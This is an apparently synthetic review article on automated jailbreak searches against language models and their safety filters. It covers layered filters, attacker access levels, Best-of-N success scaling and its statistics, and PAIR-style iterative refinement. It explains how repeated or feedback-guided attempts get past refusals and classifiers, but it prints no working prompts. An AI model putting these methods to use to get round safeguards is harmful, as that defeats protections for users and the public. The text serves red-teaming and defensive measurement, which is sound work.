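# Iterative search-based jailbreak attacks on language model safety filters

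## Safety filters, jailbreaks and what an attacker can see

Companies that offer large language models to the public, such as OpenAI with GPT and Anthropic with Claude, use safeguards to try to stop the models from helping with tasks like making chemical weapons or breaking into computer systems. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards and produces the content they are meant to block. Some people write jailbreaks by hand. Others search for them by repeatedly sending inputs, checking the responses, and having a program, often a second language model, write the next attempts. Such searches raise the question of how much protection remains when an attacker can try ten times, or ten thousand.

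*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the US standards agency NIST's standard vocabulary for this field. It classes jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the system's own user. Indirect prompt injection is a separate problem, in which a third party hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will process, and the user is often the victim.

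### Two layers of safeguard

One safeguard is inside the model. Developers train it to refuse harmful requests, and the refusals come from the same network that writes the answers. The other sits outside. A safety filter is a classifier, separate from the model that answers, which blocks or flags harmful inputs or outputs. An input filter checks the prompt before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the reply before it reaches the user. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the whole arrangement as

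Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

where P is the prompt and each filter either lets text through unchanged or replaces it with a block. An attack on this system succeeds only if the input filter passes P, the output filter passes the reply, and the reply really does serve the harmful goal. The last point needs someone to rule on it. That is the judge, a person or a model that decides whether a reply counts as a successful jailbreak. The target, in the sense used here, is the model together with its filters, though many papers use the word for the bare model.

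The difference matters a lot in practice. Xin and colleagues ran ten published attacks on 417 harmful prompts and found that at least one filter could detect nearly all of the techniques. AutoDAN, an automated attack from 2023, got harmful output from the small open model Mistral-7B on 98% of prompts when there were no filters. Only 13% of its attempts passed the filter LlamaGuard at both the input and the output stage. Most of these attacks were designed to overcome the model's refusals and took no account of filters, so the test probably overstates how well filters work. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) included attacks aimed at classifiers and still found a large effect. Filters around Claude cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%.

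In June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced that he had "liberated" it and posted screenshots on sensitive topics. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that he had coaxed the model past its conversational refusals, a longstanding weakness of nearly all language models, and that this does not affect the separate classifiers guarding the most dangerous subjects. It added that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5. The system hands requests in sensitive areas to an older, weaker model. Anthropic is an interested party, but the distinction between refusals and classifiers is real, and its product line depends on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version describes one model in two forms. Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards in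 areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 has a different level of these safeguards.

Safety filters can cause over-refusal, which means blocking or refusing ordinary users' harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately sets Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers with a "safety margin", so only requests that look very clearly safe get through, and some harmless ones are blocked.

Developers also keep flags, which are records that a filter found an input or output suspicious. A flag can matter even when the filter blocks nothing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists offline detection as a separate layer alongside trained refusals and system-level classifiers, and describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk. An attacker who draws attention may therefore face stricter refusals than when he started.

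The usual argument for adding a second layer is that the layers' miss probabilities multiply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows that if layer i misses an attack with probability mᵢ and the layers fail independently, all of them miss it with probability m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ. Two independent layers that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a hundred. In general, the probability that two layers both miss an attack is m₁ times the probability that the second fails given that the first has failed. If both always fail on the same inputs, that second factor is 1 and the extra layer adds nothing. Vassilev and colleagues warn that the failures of filters built on language models may correlate with those of the models they monitor.

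*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tried to measure the overlap using φ, a correlation for yes-or-no outcomes that is 0 when two sets of failures are unrelated and 1 when they coincide. Two runs of the same attack on the same undefended model had a φ of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a φ clearly above that. Most of the overlap (71% or 83%, depending on the statistical model) came from the difficulty of the requests themselves, since some are easy to extract whatever the safeguard. The overlap is a reason not to multiply miss rates taken from separate tests, though it doesn't prove that the safeguards share a blind spot. A second reason is that a filter has no single miss rate, because the rate varies with the attack. In the same study, one guard model cut a genetic search's success from 74% to 3% but let through 19% under a different attack with a thirtieth of the budget.

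How a filter is connected to the other defences also matters. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, first used a classifier to decide which prompts needed extra protection. The classifier labelled 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of all the successful attacks. The researchers then removed the classifier and applied the protection to every request. A filter gives the system a second chance to catch an attack if it can only add a block, but it becomes a single point of failure if it can switch off other defences.

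### Three levels of access

An attacker's options depend heavily on what the target returns. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three settings.

In the "white-box" setting, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access to it, and can also run it without any filter. An attacker with access to scores cannot see the internals but receives numbers along with the output, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. An attacker with access to replies sees only the final text.

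A search has much less to work with in the third setting than in the second, because a score can show that one failed attempt came closer than another and a bare "blocked" cannot. Replies from the model itself are more informative than a block but less informative than a score, since an attacker can tell a half-answer from a flat refusal. Members of the public who use a commercial chatbot are usually in this third setting. Bayoumi and colleagues model such a user, who cannot see the weights, the scores or the developer's hidden instructions, and who knows only what the replies reveal about which defence is running. In their set-up, a blocked reply comes back as an ordinary refusal.

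Developers have some control over an attacker's level of access. Vassilev and colleagues note that returning less detail with each output and capping the number of queries can make attacks harder, but both can also get in the way of legitimate use. They also note that some jailbreaks transfer between models, so an attacker can develop one on an open-weight model, with full access, and then use it against a closed one.

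An attacker who sees only replies can partly make up for the missing score by grading each reply with their own judge as a substitute. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) treats the attacker's scoring function and the true one as different, and bases a defence on that difference. The system misleads the search by returning harmless replies that look like successes. Anthropic made a related observation about a public challenge it ran in February 2025. Contestants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough to count, while a real wrongdoer would have to follow the instructions to find out.

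### The search loop

Nearly every automated attack repeats the same four steps. The attacker *proposes* one or more candidate inputs, *queries* the target with them, *scores* the results, and *keeps* the most promising candidates as the starting point for new proposals. The loop ends at the first success or when the attacker uses up the query budget, which is the number of inputs they may send to the target.

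An attacker can use that budget for breadth, depth or both. Breadth is the number of attempts made in parallel, without using each other's results, and belongs to the propose step. Depth is the number of successive rounds in which an attempt is revised based on earlier replies, which is possible only because the keep step feeds back into the next proposal. A search with b attempts in each of d rounds uses b × d queries, so a budget of 100 allows 100 parallel attempts, ten lines of attack with ten rounds each, or one line with 100 rounds. Best-of-N is at the breadth extreme, making N separate attempts and succeeding if any one of them works. Methods such as PAIR, in which a second language model reads each reply and rewrites its prompt, are at the depth extreme.

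An ordinary benchmark, which sends each prompt from a fixed list once, is this loop with a budget of one attempt. Bayoumi and colleagues compared that with a budget of ten, with and without access to the model's replies. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with no added defence, the fixed prompts succeeded on 34.0% of 300 harmful requests, while an attacker that could read the replies succeeded on 74.3%. An attacker that learned only that each attempt had failed, and never saw a reply, still succeeded on 70 of a sample of 100 of those requests. Its retries were not quite independent, because it knew about the failures, but on this model most of the gain came from retrying rather than from reading the replies.

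The loop does not depend on the level of access. Nasr and colleagues fit four families of attack into it: gradient methods, reinforcement learning (which trains the proposing model on its own successes), search methods such as genetic algorithms, and human attackers. The families differ mainly in where the proposals come from.

### Origins in attacks on image classifiers

Such attacks are older than chatbots. Vassilev and colleagues trace attacks on spam filters to 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently showed how to fool neural networks by following gradients. Changing an image too slightly for a person to notice could make a network classify a tiger cat as a bus. These methods needed access to the model's internals, or at least its scores, and few real systems provide either.

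The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), uses only the classifier's final label. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, which may be pure noise, and moves it in small random steps towards the original picture. It keeps a step only if the classifier still gets the new image wrong. Repeated often enough, this yields an image that looks like the original and still fools the classifier. On one standard network, the typical difference from the original image, measured as squared distance, was about half that of one leading gradient-based attack and about one and a half times that of another. This was a surprisingly good result given how little information the attack used. The attack also worked on two commercial image-recognition models from the company Clarifai.

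The Boundary Attack already uses a loop of propose, query, score and keep, but the method carries over imperfectly to language models. It starts with an input that fools the model and makes the alteration less noticeable, whereas a jailbreak search usually starts with failed prompts and looks for the first one that works. The search also can't change words by tiny amounts, as an image attack can with pixels, and it needs a judge to recognise a harmful reply, which is harder to identify than a wrong label.

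The first jailbreaks of chatbots were handwritten and typically wrapped the request in role-play. Several automated attacks appeared in 2023, and Nasr and colleagues recall that researchers at first treated the task much like the image problem. GCG used gradients to find a short string of characters that makes refusal less likely, which took roughly 250,000 queries per string. AutoDAN used a genetic algorithm. PAIR and TAP used a language model to propose prompts and needed only the target's replies. These methods remain the usual baselines, although newer systems have had years to adapt to them.

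### Who runs these searches

People who search for jailbreaks include those who want the harmful content and hobbyists who enjoy the contest. A good part of the published work comes from defenders. OpenAI runs automated searches against its own systems to find universal jailbreaks, which are single jailbreaks that work across many different harmful requests. It used the jailbreaks it found to improve its filters' coverage for GPT-5.6. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it re-ran the jailbreaks from earlier test periods to make sure they no longer worked.

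Universal jailbreaks get this attention because an attacker who finds one can reuse it across questions. Causing serious harm tends to take several steps, and without a universal jailbreak the attacker may need a new search for each question. The number of questions a jailbreak must work on to count as universal is partly a matter of convention. Anthropic required detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions in a two-month test of its prototype classifiers, and set eight questions in its public challenge of February 2025. The company's later severity scale treats universality as a matter of degree.

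Companies also pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in the ten-question test, and it now takes reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. Academic and industry researchers look for jailbreaks to check other people's claims. Nasr and colleagues, whose team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, broke twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

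Governments also test language models because the harms in question touch national security. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated leading models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, presents the results as evidence for governments, industry and the public. Computer Weekly reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over multiple model generations, and UKTN (2025) puts the improvement at roughly 40-fold. The testers were experts, and they eventually broke every system they tested. Nasr and colleagues judged in October 2025 that skilled people routinely beat automated attacks, but in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems.

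## Breadth: many separate attempts

Best-of-N is the easiest search to analyse because no attempt depends on earlier ones, so its result on a harmful request depends only on the chance that a single attempt works and the number of attempts. Researchers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests in a test set for which an attack succeeds. ASR@N is that share when the attacker may make N attempts at each request. Ordinary benchmarks measure ASR@1, while ASR@100 counts a request as broken if at least one of 100 attempts produces the harmful content. Tests of programming ability use the same quantity, called pass@k, and much of the mathematics comes from them.

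### The 2024 experiments

The best-known results come from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and sent up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each to eight language models. GPT-4o graded the replies, and the researchers then read every reply it had marked as a jailbreak. They counted a reply as a success if it gave information relevant to the request, even if the information was incomplete.

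Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful content for 0.6% of requests when asked once in plain form. That figure rose to 41% within 100 altered attempts and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o reached 50% at 100 attempts, at a cost of about $9, and 89% at 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 0% on a single plain request to 50%. These models are now old, and the percentages don't carry over to current systems.

The experiments are also better evidence about trained refusals than about safety filters. The researchers switched off Gemini's optional filter, reasoning that a real attacker would do the same.

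Repetition alone did not explain the results. On three models, 500 altered attempts broke between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests as 500 repeats of the plain request. The researchers also noticed a regularity in how success grew. On most models it followed

−log(ASR@N) ≈ a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants that differ between models. When ASR is close to 1, −log(ASR) is almost the same as 1 − ASR, so the share of requests still unbroken falls roughly as a power of N. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, though it came out too low on the models that the attack broke most often.

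### Why the average chance misleads

Let p be the probability that one attempt at a particular request succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 1%, an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding within 69 attempts, a 63% chance within 100 and a 95% chance within 300. A safeguard that stops 99 in 100 attempts at a request is therefore weak protection against anyone willing to keep trying.

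A test set contains many requests, each with its own probability pᵢ. ASR@N is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N over all of them. Averaging the pᵢ first and then applying the formula gives a different result when the pᵢ differ. If every request has p = 1%, ASR@1 is 1% and ASR@100 is about 63%. If instead one request in ten has p = 10% and the rest have p = 0, ASR@1 is still 1%, but ASR@100 is only about 10%, and more attempts cannot raise it above 10%.

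For a given ASR@1, repeated attempts raise the success rate most when all requests are equally hard. The probability that all N attempts on a request fail, (1 − p)^N, is a convex function of p, so spreading out the p values raises its average.

The gap between the predicted and measured ASR@100 can be very large. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, ran two attacks on a system with the filter LlamaGuard-3 in front of the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, making 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. ("Depth" in the title does not refer to successive rounds of revision.) One attack succeeded on 5.1% of attempts and the other on 0.2%. Putting those averages into the formula gives an ASR@100 above 99% for the first and about 18% for the second, but the measured values were 13% and 16%. The first attack succeeded about twenty-five times as often per attempt but on no more requests,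 because nearly all its successes were on the same few.

Some of this unevenness comes from the requests themselves. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many attempts each one took and compared the rankings between models. The rank correlations were typically 0.6 to 0.8, so a request that took many attempts on one model tended to take many on the others.

### How exponentials add up to a power law

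For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks by the same factor with each additional attempt. This exponential decay is much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) asked how the average across requests could follow a power law when each request decays exponentially.

Progress slows because early attempts break the easy requests, leaving those with a smaller chance p of breaking on each attempt. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of p values near zero behaves like p^(b−1). If b is below 1, that density rises steeply as p approaches zero, so the test set contains many requests that are nearly unbreakable.

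The theorem also explains why success against Llama 3 8B, an exception in the 2024 data, grew faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on every request within its budget, so no group of very hard requests slowed the growth.

Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that test design partly explains the power laws. Benchmark designers aim for a spread of difficulty, and researchers are more likely to write about a clean curve than a messy one. If test design does contribute, the exponent depends on the test set as well as the model, so a developer can't treat it as a fixed property of a safeguard.

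### Forecasting from a small test

Ten thousand attempts at every request are expensive, so testers want to predict large-N results from small samples. Suppose a tester has made n attempts at a request and s of them worked. The standard estimate of the chance of success within N attempts is

1 − C(n − s, N) / C(n, N),

where C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of N recorded attempts that contain no success. With 3 successes in 100 attempts, for instance, a random batch of 10 contains at least one success about 27% of the time. The estimate is unbiased, but as Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out, it requires at least as many recorded attempts as the N in question. A hundred attempts per request give no figure for ASR@1,000.

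Using s/n as the true p in 1 − (1 − p)^N underestimates the chance of breaking requests that have not yet broken. A request with p = 0.5% has a 61% chance of not breaking in 100 attempts. If it doesn't break, s/n is zero and the formula gives a zero chance of breaking it in any number of attempts, although 1,000 attempts would break it more than 99% of the time.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the whole distribution of p values. They assume it is a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a given average, a smaller α means that more requests have p values close to zero. They choose the α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most likely. A request with no successes in 100 attempts is evidence that some requests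 are very hard, but under this model it could still succeed in later attempts.

Under this assumption, the share of requests still unbroken after many attempts is

1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This is a power law with exponent α. The table adds a Beta-distributed test set to the two earlier examples. All three have the same ASR@1.

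| Attempts per request | Every request at 1% | One in ten at 10%, the rest at 0 | Beta spread (α = 0.4, β = 39.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 40% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 10% | 73% |

For forecasting, Feng and colleagues prefer an "anchored" version, which starts from a measured ASR@n and uses the fitted α only for the growth after that point:

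ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 40% of requests within 100 attempts, leaving 60% unbroken, and the fitted α is 0.4. Going to 1,000 attempts multiplies the unbroken share by (100/1,000)^0.4, which is about 0.40, and leaves 24%. The forecast for ASR@1,000 is therefore about 76%. Another tenfold increase in attempts would bring it to about 90%.

The table gives 73% for a similar case because the power law is an approximation that is rough when n is not much larger than β. Feng and colleagues supply a correction. In their data β was usually below 2, and for those values the approximation is accurate to within about one percentage point from 20 attempts onwards.

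Risk grows faster when α is larger. In the same example, the attack would reach 95% after roughly 2,200 attempts per request with α = 0.8, and after about 50,000 with α = 0.4. Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α makes risk grow rapidly, but their formula implies the opposite.

They tested the method on the 159 HarmBench requests, using all twelve combinations of three attacks, two models and two automated judges. From 100 attempts per request, the anchored estimate predicted ASR@1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the shortcut. The abstract and results give both figures, but the introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66. The anchored estimate's largest error was about six points, on a combination where the true figure was 89% and the shortcut predicted 67%. Several combinations were close to 100% by 1,000 attempts, which makes a small error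 easier to achieve, but the improvement over the shortcut was largest on the other combinations.

The same experiments show that ranking attacks by a single attempt can be misleading. ADV-LLM, in which a specially trained model writes the attack text, did better against GPT-4.1-mini on the first attempt than the random alterations from 2024. By 15 attempts, the random alterations had overtaken it, and at 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

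The Beta model does not fit every attack. Zhang and colleagues applied a variant of it to one of their attacks, and it gave 55.3% at N = 100, where they had measured 67.0%. A single Beta curve could not match the data because some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others only rarely. They had changed both the model and the fitting method, so this is not a clean test of the original. They drew no conclusions beyond N = 100, which seems right because the variant poorly matched the data used to fit it.

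Kazdan and colleagues proposed fitting a Beta distribution a few months before Feng and colleagues did. They explained that extending a straight line from the early part of the curve is unreliable because the points all come from the same attempts, so their errors are linked. Some of these straight-line forecasts exceeded 100%. They also recommend devoting more of a test budget to the requests where attacks have succeeded least often, because results at large N depend on those requests.

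Forecasting bad behaviour across a whole user base is a related problem. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad behaviour, fits a curve to the highest of those probabilities, and extends it to the number of queries a deployed model receives. The forecast depends on future queries resembling past ones. That may be reasonable for ordinary users, but attackers have good reason to send different queries.

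### The dispute over the curve's shape

Researchers disagree about whether the exponent is constant. The answer has little effect on a forecast from 100 attempts to 1,000, but a large effect on a forecast from 100 to a million.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong enough attack changes the law. Their formula for the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is

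1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN).

The constant μ depends on the safest requests. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest request has a nonzero chance of breaking on each attempt, μ is above zero and the exponential factor eventually dominates. With μ = 0.01, that factor is 0.37 at 100 attempts and less than 0.0001 at 1,000.

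Halder and colleagues found that when they repeatedly sampled responses to plain requests from open Llama and OLMo models, attack success grew as a power law in the number of attempts. Adding attack text optimised by GCG or AutoDAN could shift this towards exponential growth, as it did on Llama-3.2-3B. A stronger model, from the GPT-4.5 generation, stayed close to a power law even under attack. They conclude that the type of growth depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

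In *Escaping Alignment* (September 2026), Biroli rejects the constant exponent and explains the exponential part differently. In his "trap model", which borrows from the physics of glass, each request has a barrier between refusal and compliance. Each altered version of the prompt adds a random amount to the barrier's height, and the chance of getting over it falls exponentially with the total height. If the effective barriers of different requests follow a bell curve, p follows a log-normal distribution. That distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so the exponent keeps rising slowly as N grows.

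He made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests from AdvBench, another standard collection. The measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at N = 2 to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Under the Beta model, the exponent also rises at small N, but then it settles at α. The measured exponent never settled, which is a problem for the model.

Biroli also compared the two models' forecasts by fitting both to data from up to 100 altered prompts and predicting the share of requests that would remain unbroken after up to 10,000. On two small Qwen models, his model's predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, against 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta model. On the smaller Qwen model, both forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. His model used extra data, with up to 300 replies to each altered prompt.

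He attributes the exponential part to the finite size of every test set. The curve for 400 requests is a sum of 400 exponential curves. Once an attack has broken nearly everything else, the hardest request dominates the sum and the curve becomes purely exponential. In his data the exponent then jumped from about 2 to about 100. To check this explanation, he drew random subsets of the requests and found that the switch to an exponential came later in larger sets. If p had a floor that applied to all requests, the switch would come at roughly the same place in any reasonably large set.

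This effect must occur in any finite test set if the attacker continues for long enough, and it fits the exception for Llama 3 8B. It does not rule out Halder and colleagues' explanation, because Biroli did not test the optimised attack text that produced their exponential curves. But a stronger attack also raises the p of the hardest request, so the finite-set break could appear even in a short experiment. Both explanations therefore predict the same contrast between plain and attacked requests. Repeating that comparison on test sets of several sizes would distinguish them.

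Biroli's evidence is limited to open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. In most experiments he disturbed the model's internal representation of the prompt instead of the prompt's text, although a check with altered text gave similar results. His main automated judge was also poor. When people reviewed a sample of the replies it had marked as jailbreaks on one model, they found only 14% harmful. The forecasts remained accurate with a stricter judge, but the exponential break moved beyond 10,000 attempts, so its position depends on the judge as well as the test set.

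*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* proposes another shape, a saturating exponential, which rises quickly and then levels off. It plots success against the attacker's computing effort rather than the number of attempts, so its curve is not directly comparable with curves based on attempts. A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some requests had p = 0, as in the second example in the table. No finite test can establish that p is 0, because a request with a one-in-a-million chance of success would look the same after 10,000 failures.

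### Whether the attempts are independent

All the Best-of-N formulas assume that each attempt at a given request is a fresh draw with the same p. Failures don't change p, but they are evidence about its value. In the Beta example from the table, the first attempt at a random request has a 1% chance of success. After 100 failures at that request, the chance on the next attempt is α / (α + β + 100), or about 0.3%, because the failures are evidence that the request is one of the hard ones.

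The assumption fails completely if the attempts are copies of each other. Zhang and colleagues found this fault in their own experiment, where one attack used a single fixed prompt for each request. They had also set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its replies, to zero, so the hundred attempts were one attempt repeated, apart from small computing variations. Reading the replies did not reveal the problem because each one looked normal. They raised the temperature, ran everything again, and now recommend counting how many of the replies to each request differ.

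The subset formula would not reveal such a fault. It correctly describes the recorded attempts however they were produced, but the result applies to a real attacker only if the attempts were separate. The result also doesn't depend on the order of the attempts, so it would not reveal that a system became stricter halfway through.

Filters make the problem worse because a classifier usually gives the same result for the same input. Zhang and colleagues counted how often prompts got past LlamaGuard-3. When they sent one fixed prompt 100 times for each of 100 requests, 10 requests passed every time, 86 never passed, and 4 passed some of the time. When they sent 100 different versions of each request, 53 requests got through at least once, even though the filter blocked a much larger share of the individual prompts. The model could still refuse prompts that passed the filter, and only 16 of those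 53 requests led to a jailbreak, compared with 13 of the 14 that got through with a fixed prompt.

When a model answers with some randomness, repeated attempts with the same prompt are only partly independent. Hughes and colleagues resent prompts that had already worked, 100 times each. The prompts worked again 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. These rates are far above the typical chance for a newly altered prompt but below 100%, so the outcome depends partly on the prompt and partly on randomness in the reply.

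Biroli therefore treats altered prompts and replies per prompt as two separate budgets. If an attacker sends N altered prompts and draws M replies to each, the chance that everything fails is

[average over prompts of (1 − p)^M]^N,

where p now belongs to one particular prompt. Only when all prompts for a request have the same p does this reduce to (1 − p)^(NM). Two experiments with the same total number of attempts can therefore give different success rates, and a published ASR@N is hard to interpret unless the researchers say what changed between attempts.

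The assumption holds up better when every attempt uses a new random prompt. Biroli estimated the difficulty of each request twice, once from 100 altered prompts with 300 replies each and once from 10,000 altered prompts with one reply each. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.85 and 0.96 on his two main models, which suggests that a request has a fairly stable p under a given attack.

That stability comes from laboratory conditions, where the model stays the same and nobody monitors the attempts. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attacks that adapt to earlier replies, because adapting changes p from one attempt to the next, usually in the attacker's favour. On a deployed system, p can also fall if repeated attempts lead the developer to flag the account and apply stricter refusals to it. In that case, 1 − (1 − p)^N with the starting p overstates the attacker's chance of succeeding at least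 once from that account.

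## Depth: revising an attempt from the replies

In iterative refinement, the attacker uses the model's reply to rewrite the prompt and then tries again, whereas in a Best-of-N search a failed attempt has no influence on the next one.

This changes the mathematics. Let p₁ be the probability that the first round succeeds on a given request, and let pₖ be the probability that round k succeeds if all the earlier rounds have failed. The probability of at least one success in d rounds is

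1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_d).

If the attacker only repeats independent attempts at that request, every pₖ equals p₁ and this becomes the Best-of-N formula. If p₁ is 1%, five independent attempts have a 4.9% chance of success. Five rounds of revision have a 28% chance if each revision doubles the chance for the next attempt, but only about 2% if each revision halves it, which is worse than starting afresh every time.

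Refinement also differs from a multi-turn attack, in which the earlier messages stay in the target's context and the attacker uses them to lead up to the harmful request. Refinement only requires the attacker to keep track of earlier attempts and replies. Many multi-turn attacks also revise their messages based on the target's replies, so some of the evidence on refinement comes from them.

### PAIR

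The standard example of refinement is PAIR, which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. An attacker model writes a prompt for a given harmful request, the target model replies, and a judge decides whether the result is a jailbreak. If so, the search stops. Otherwise, the program adds the prompt, the reply and the verdict to the attacker model's history, and the attacker model writes another prompt. Each prompt starts a new conversation with the target.

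Chao and colleagues call one such line of revisions a stream. For each request they ran 30 streams of at most three rounds, or at most 90 queries. The first round has no reply to use, so each stream contains at most two revisions. PAIR as published therefore searches broadly, with only a little depth.

They chose this split after trying up to 12 rounds. Jailbreaks were most likely to appear in the first or second round, and further rounds added less and less. Beyond 50 rounds performance dropped, because the attacker model got stuck in a loop.

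On 100 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded on 88% against the open model Vicuna, 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Llama-2 and none against Claude 2. These models are long out of date, but many newer attacks still build on its loop.

### What an attacker can learn from a reply

A score is more useful to an attacker than a written reply, which is more useful than a bare refusal. If the target returns probabilities, the attacker might see that the chance of a compliant reply was 0.1% for one failed prompt and 2% for another, and could then revise the second. A partial answer or a stated reason for refusing can also suggest what to change, but the attacker model has to interpret the text and may get it wrong.

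The judge can make mistakes too. Chao and colleagues used LlamaGuard as their judge because it rarely mistook a harmless reply for a jailbreak, but in their test it missed 47% of the replies that human annotators had marked as jailbreaks. When the judge misses a jailbreak during a refinement search, the attacker model revises a prompt that had already worked.

Information theory gives a way to measure how little a refusal reveals. If an attempt succeeds with probability q, its yes-or-no outcome carries on average

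H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when q is 50% but only 0.08 bits when q is 1%, since the attacker expected a refusal anyway. Bare refusals are therefore least informative against well-defended targets, where a search most needs guidance.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, apply this idea to everything the target returns. They write Z for what the attacker observes, T for the property the attacker wants to learn, and I(Z;T) for the mutual information between them, which is the average number of bits that one reply reveals about T. They argue that an attacker who wants an error rate of at most ε needs at least

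log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

queries. For an error rate of 1%, that is about 66 queries at 0.1 bits per query and 664 at 0.01 bits.

The formula is not a valid lower bound when T is a yes-or-no property. If both answers were equally likely and a single reply revealed the right one, I(Z;T) would be 1 bit and one query would be enough, yet the formula would give a minimum of nearly seven. It works for properties with many possible values, such as the wording of a developer's hidden instructions. Finding a prompt that works also differs from learning a fixed property of the target, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

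Kaneko and Baldwin attacked seven models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, and varied what the attacker could see. The attacks needed about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer text, about a hundred when the attacker also saw the token probabilities, and a few dozen when the model's reasoning was visible. These rough figures cover jailbreaks and also attempts to recover hidden instructions and deleted training text. The figure for visible reasoning is also hard to interpret because the researchers had to ask some models to reason step by step, which changes how a model answers as well as what the attacker sees.

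Attacks that ignored the replies needed far more queries than GCG and PAIR, which used them. But the attacks that ignored replies only paraphrased a starting prompt, so some of the difference may come from GCG and PAIR having produced better prompts, regardless of feedback.

### Do more rounds bring more success?

A search that stops at its first success can't lose anything by being allowed another round, apart from the cost. The more interesting claim is that a tenth round of revision is worth more than a fresh first attempt. The argument for it has four premises:

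1. The reply to a failed attempt shows whether the last change helped.
2. The attacker model can use that information to write a better prompt.
3. The improvements add up over many rounds, and the prompt keeps asking for the original harmful content.
4. Some of the requests that survive the early rounds can still be broken.

*Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 50 HarmBench requests by extending PAIR from three rounds to 15 against the small open model Llama-2-7B. The 12 extra rounds produced only two more successes, 11% of PAIR's total.

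They also ran their own search for 15 rounds, giving it a numerical score for each failed prompt, calculated from the probabilities that the target assigned to possible words. This search broke 60% of the requests, and 37% of those successes came after round three. That is about 11 requests, compared with two for PAIR. The two searches were much closer over the first three rounds, when the scored search broke roughly 19 requests and PAIR broke 16. On a version of Llama-3-8B with extra training against jailbreaks, 57% of the scored search's successes came after round three.

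PAIR therefore didn't stall for lack of breakable requests. The scored search broke about 12 more requests than PAIR did, which supports the fourth premise. The first and third premises seem to be the weak ones.

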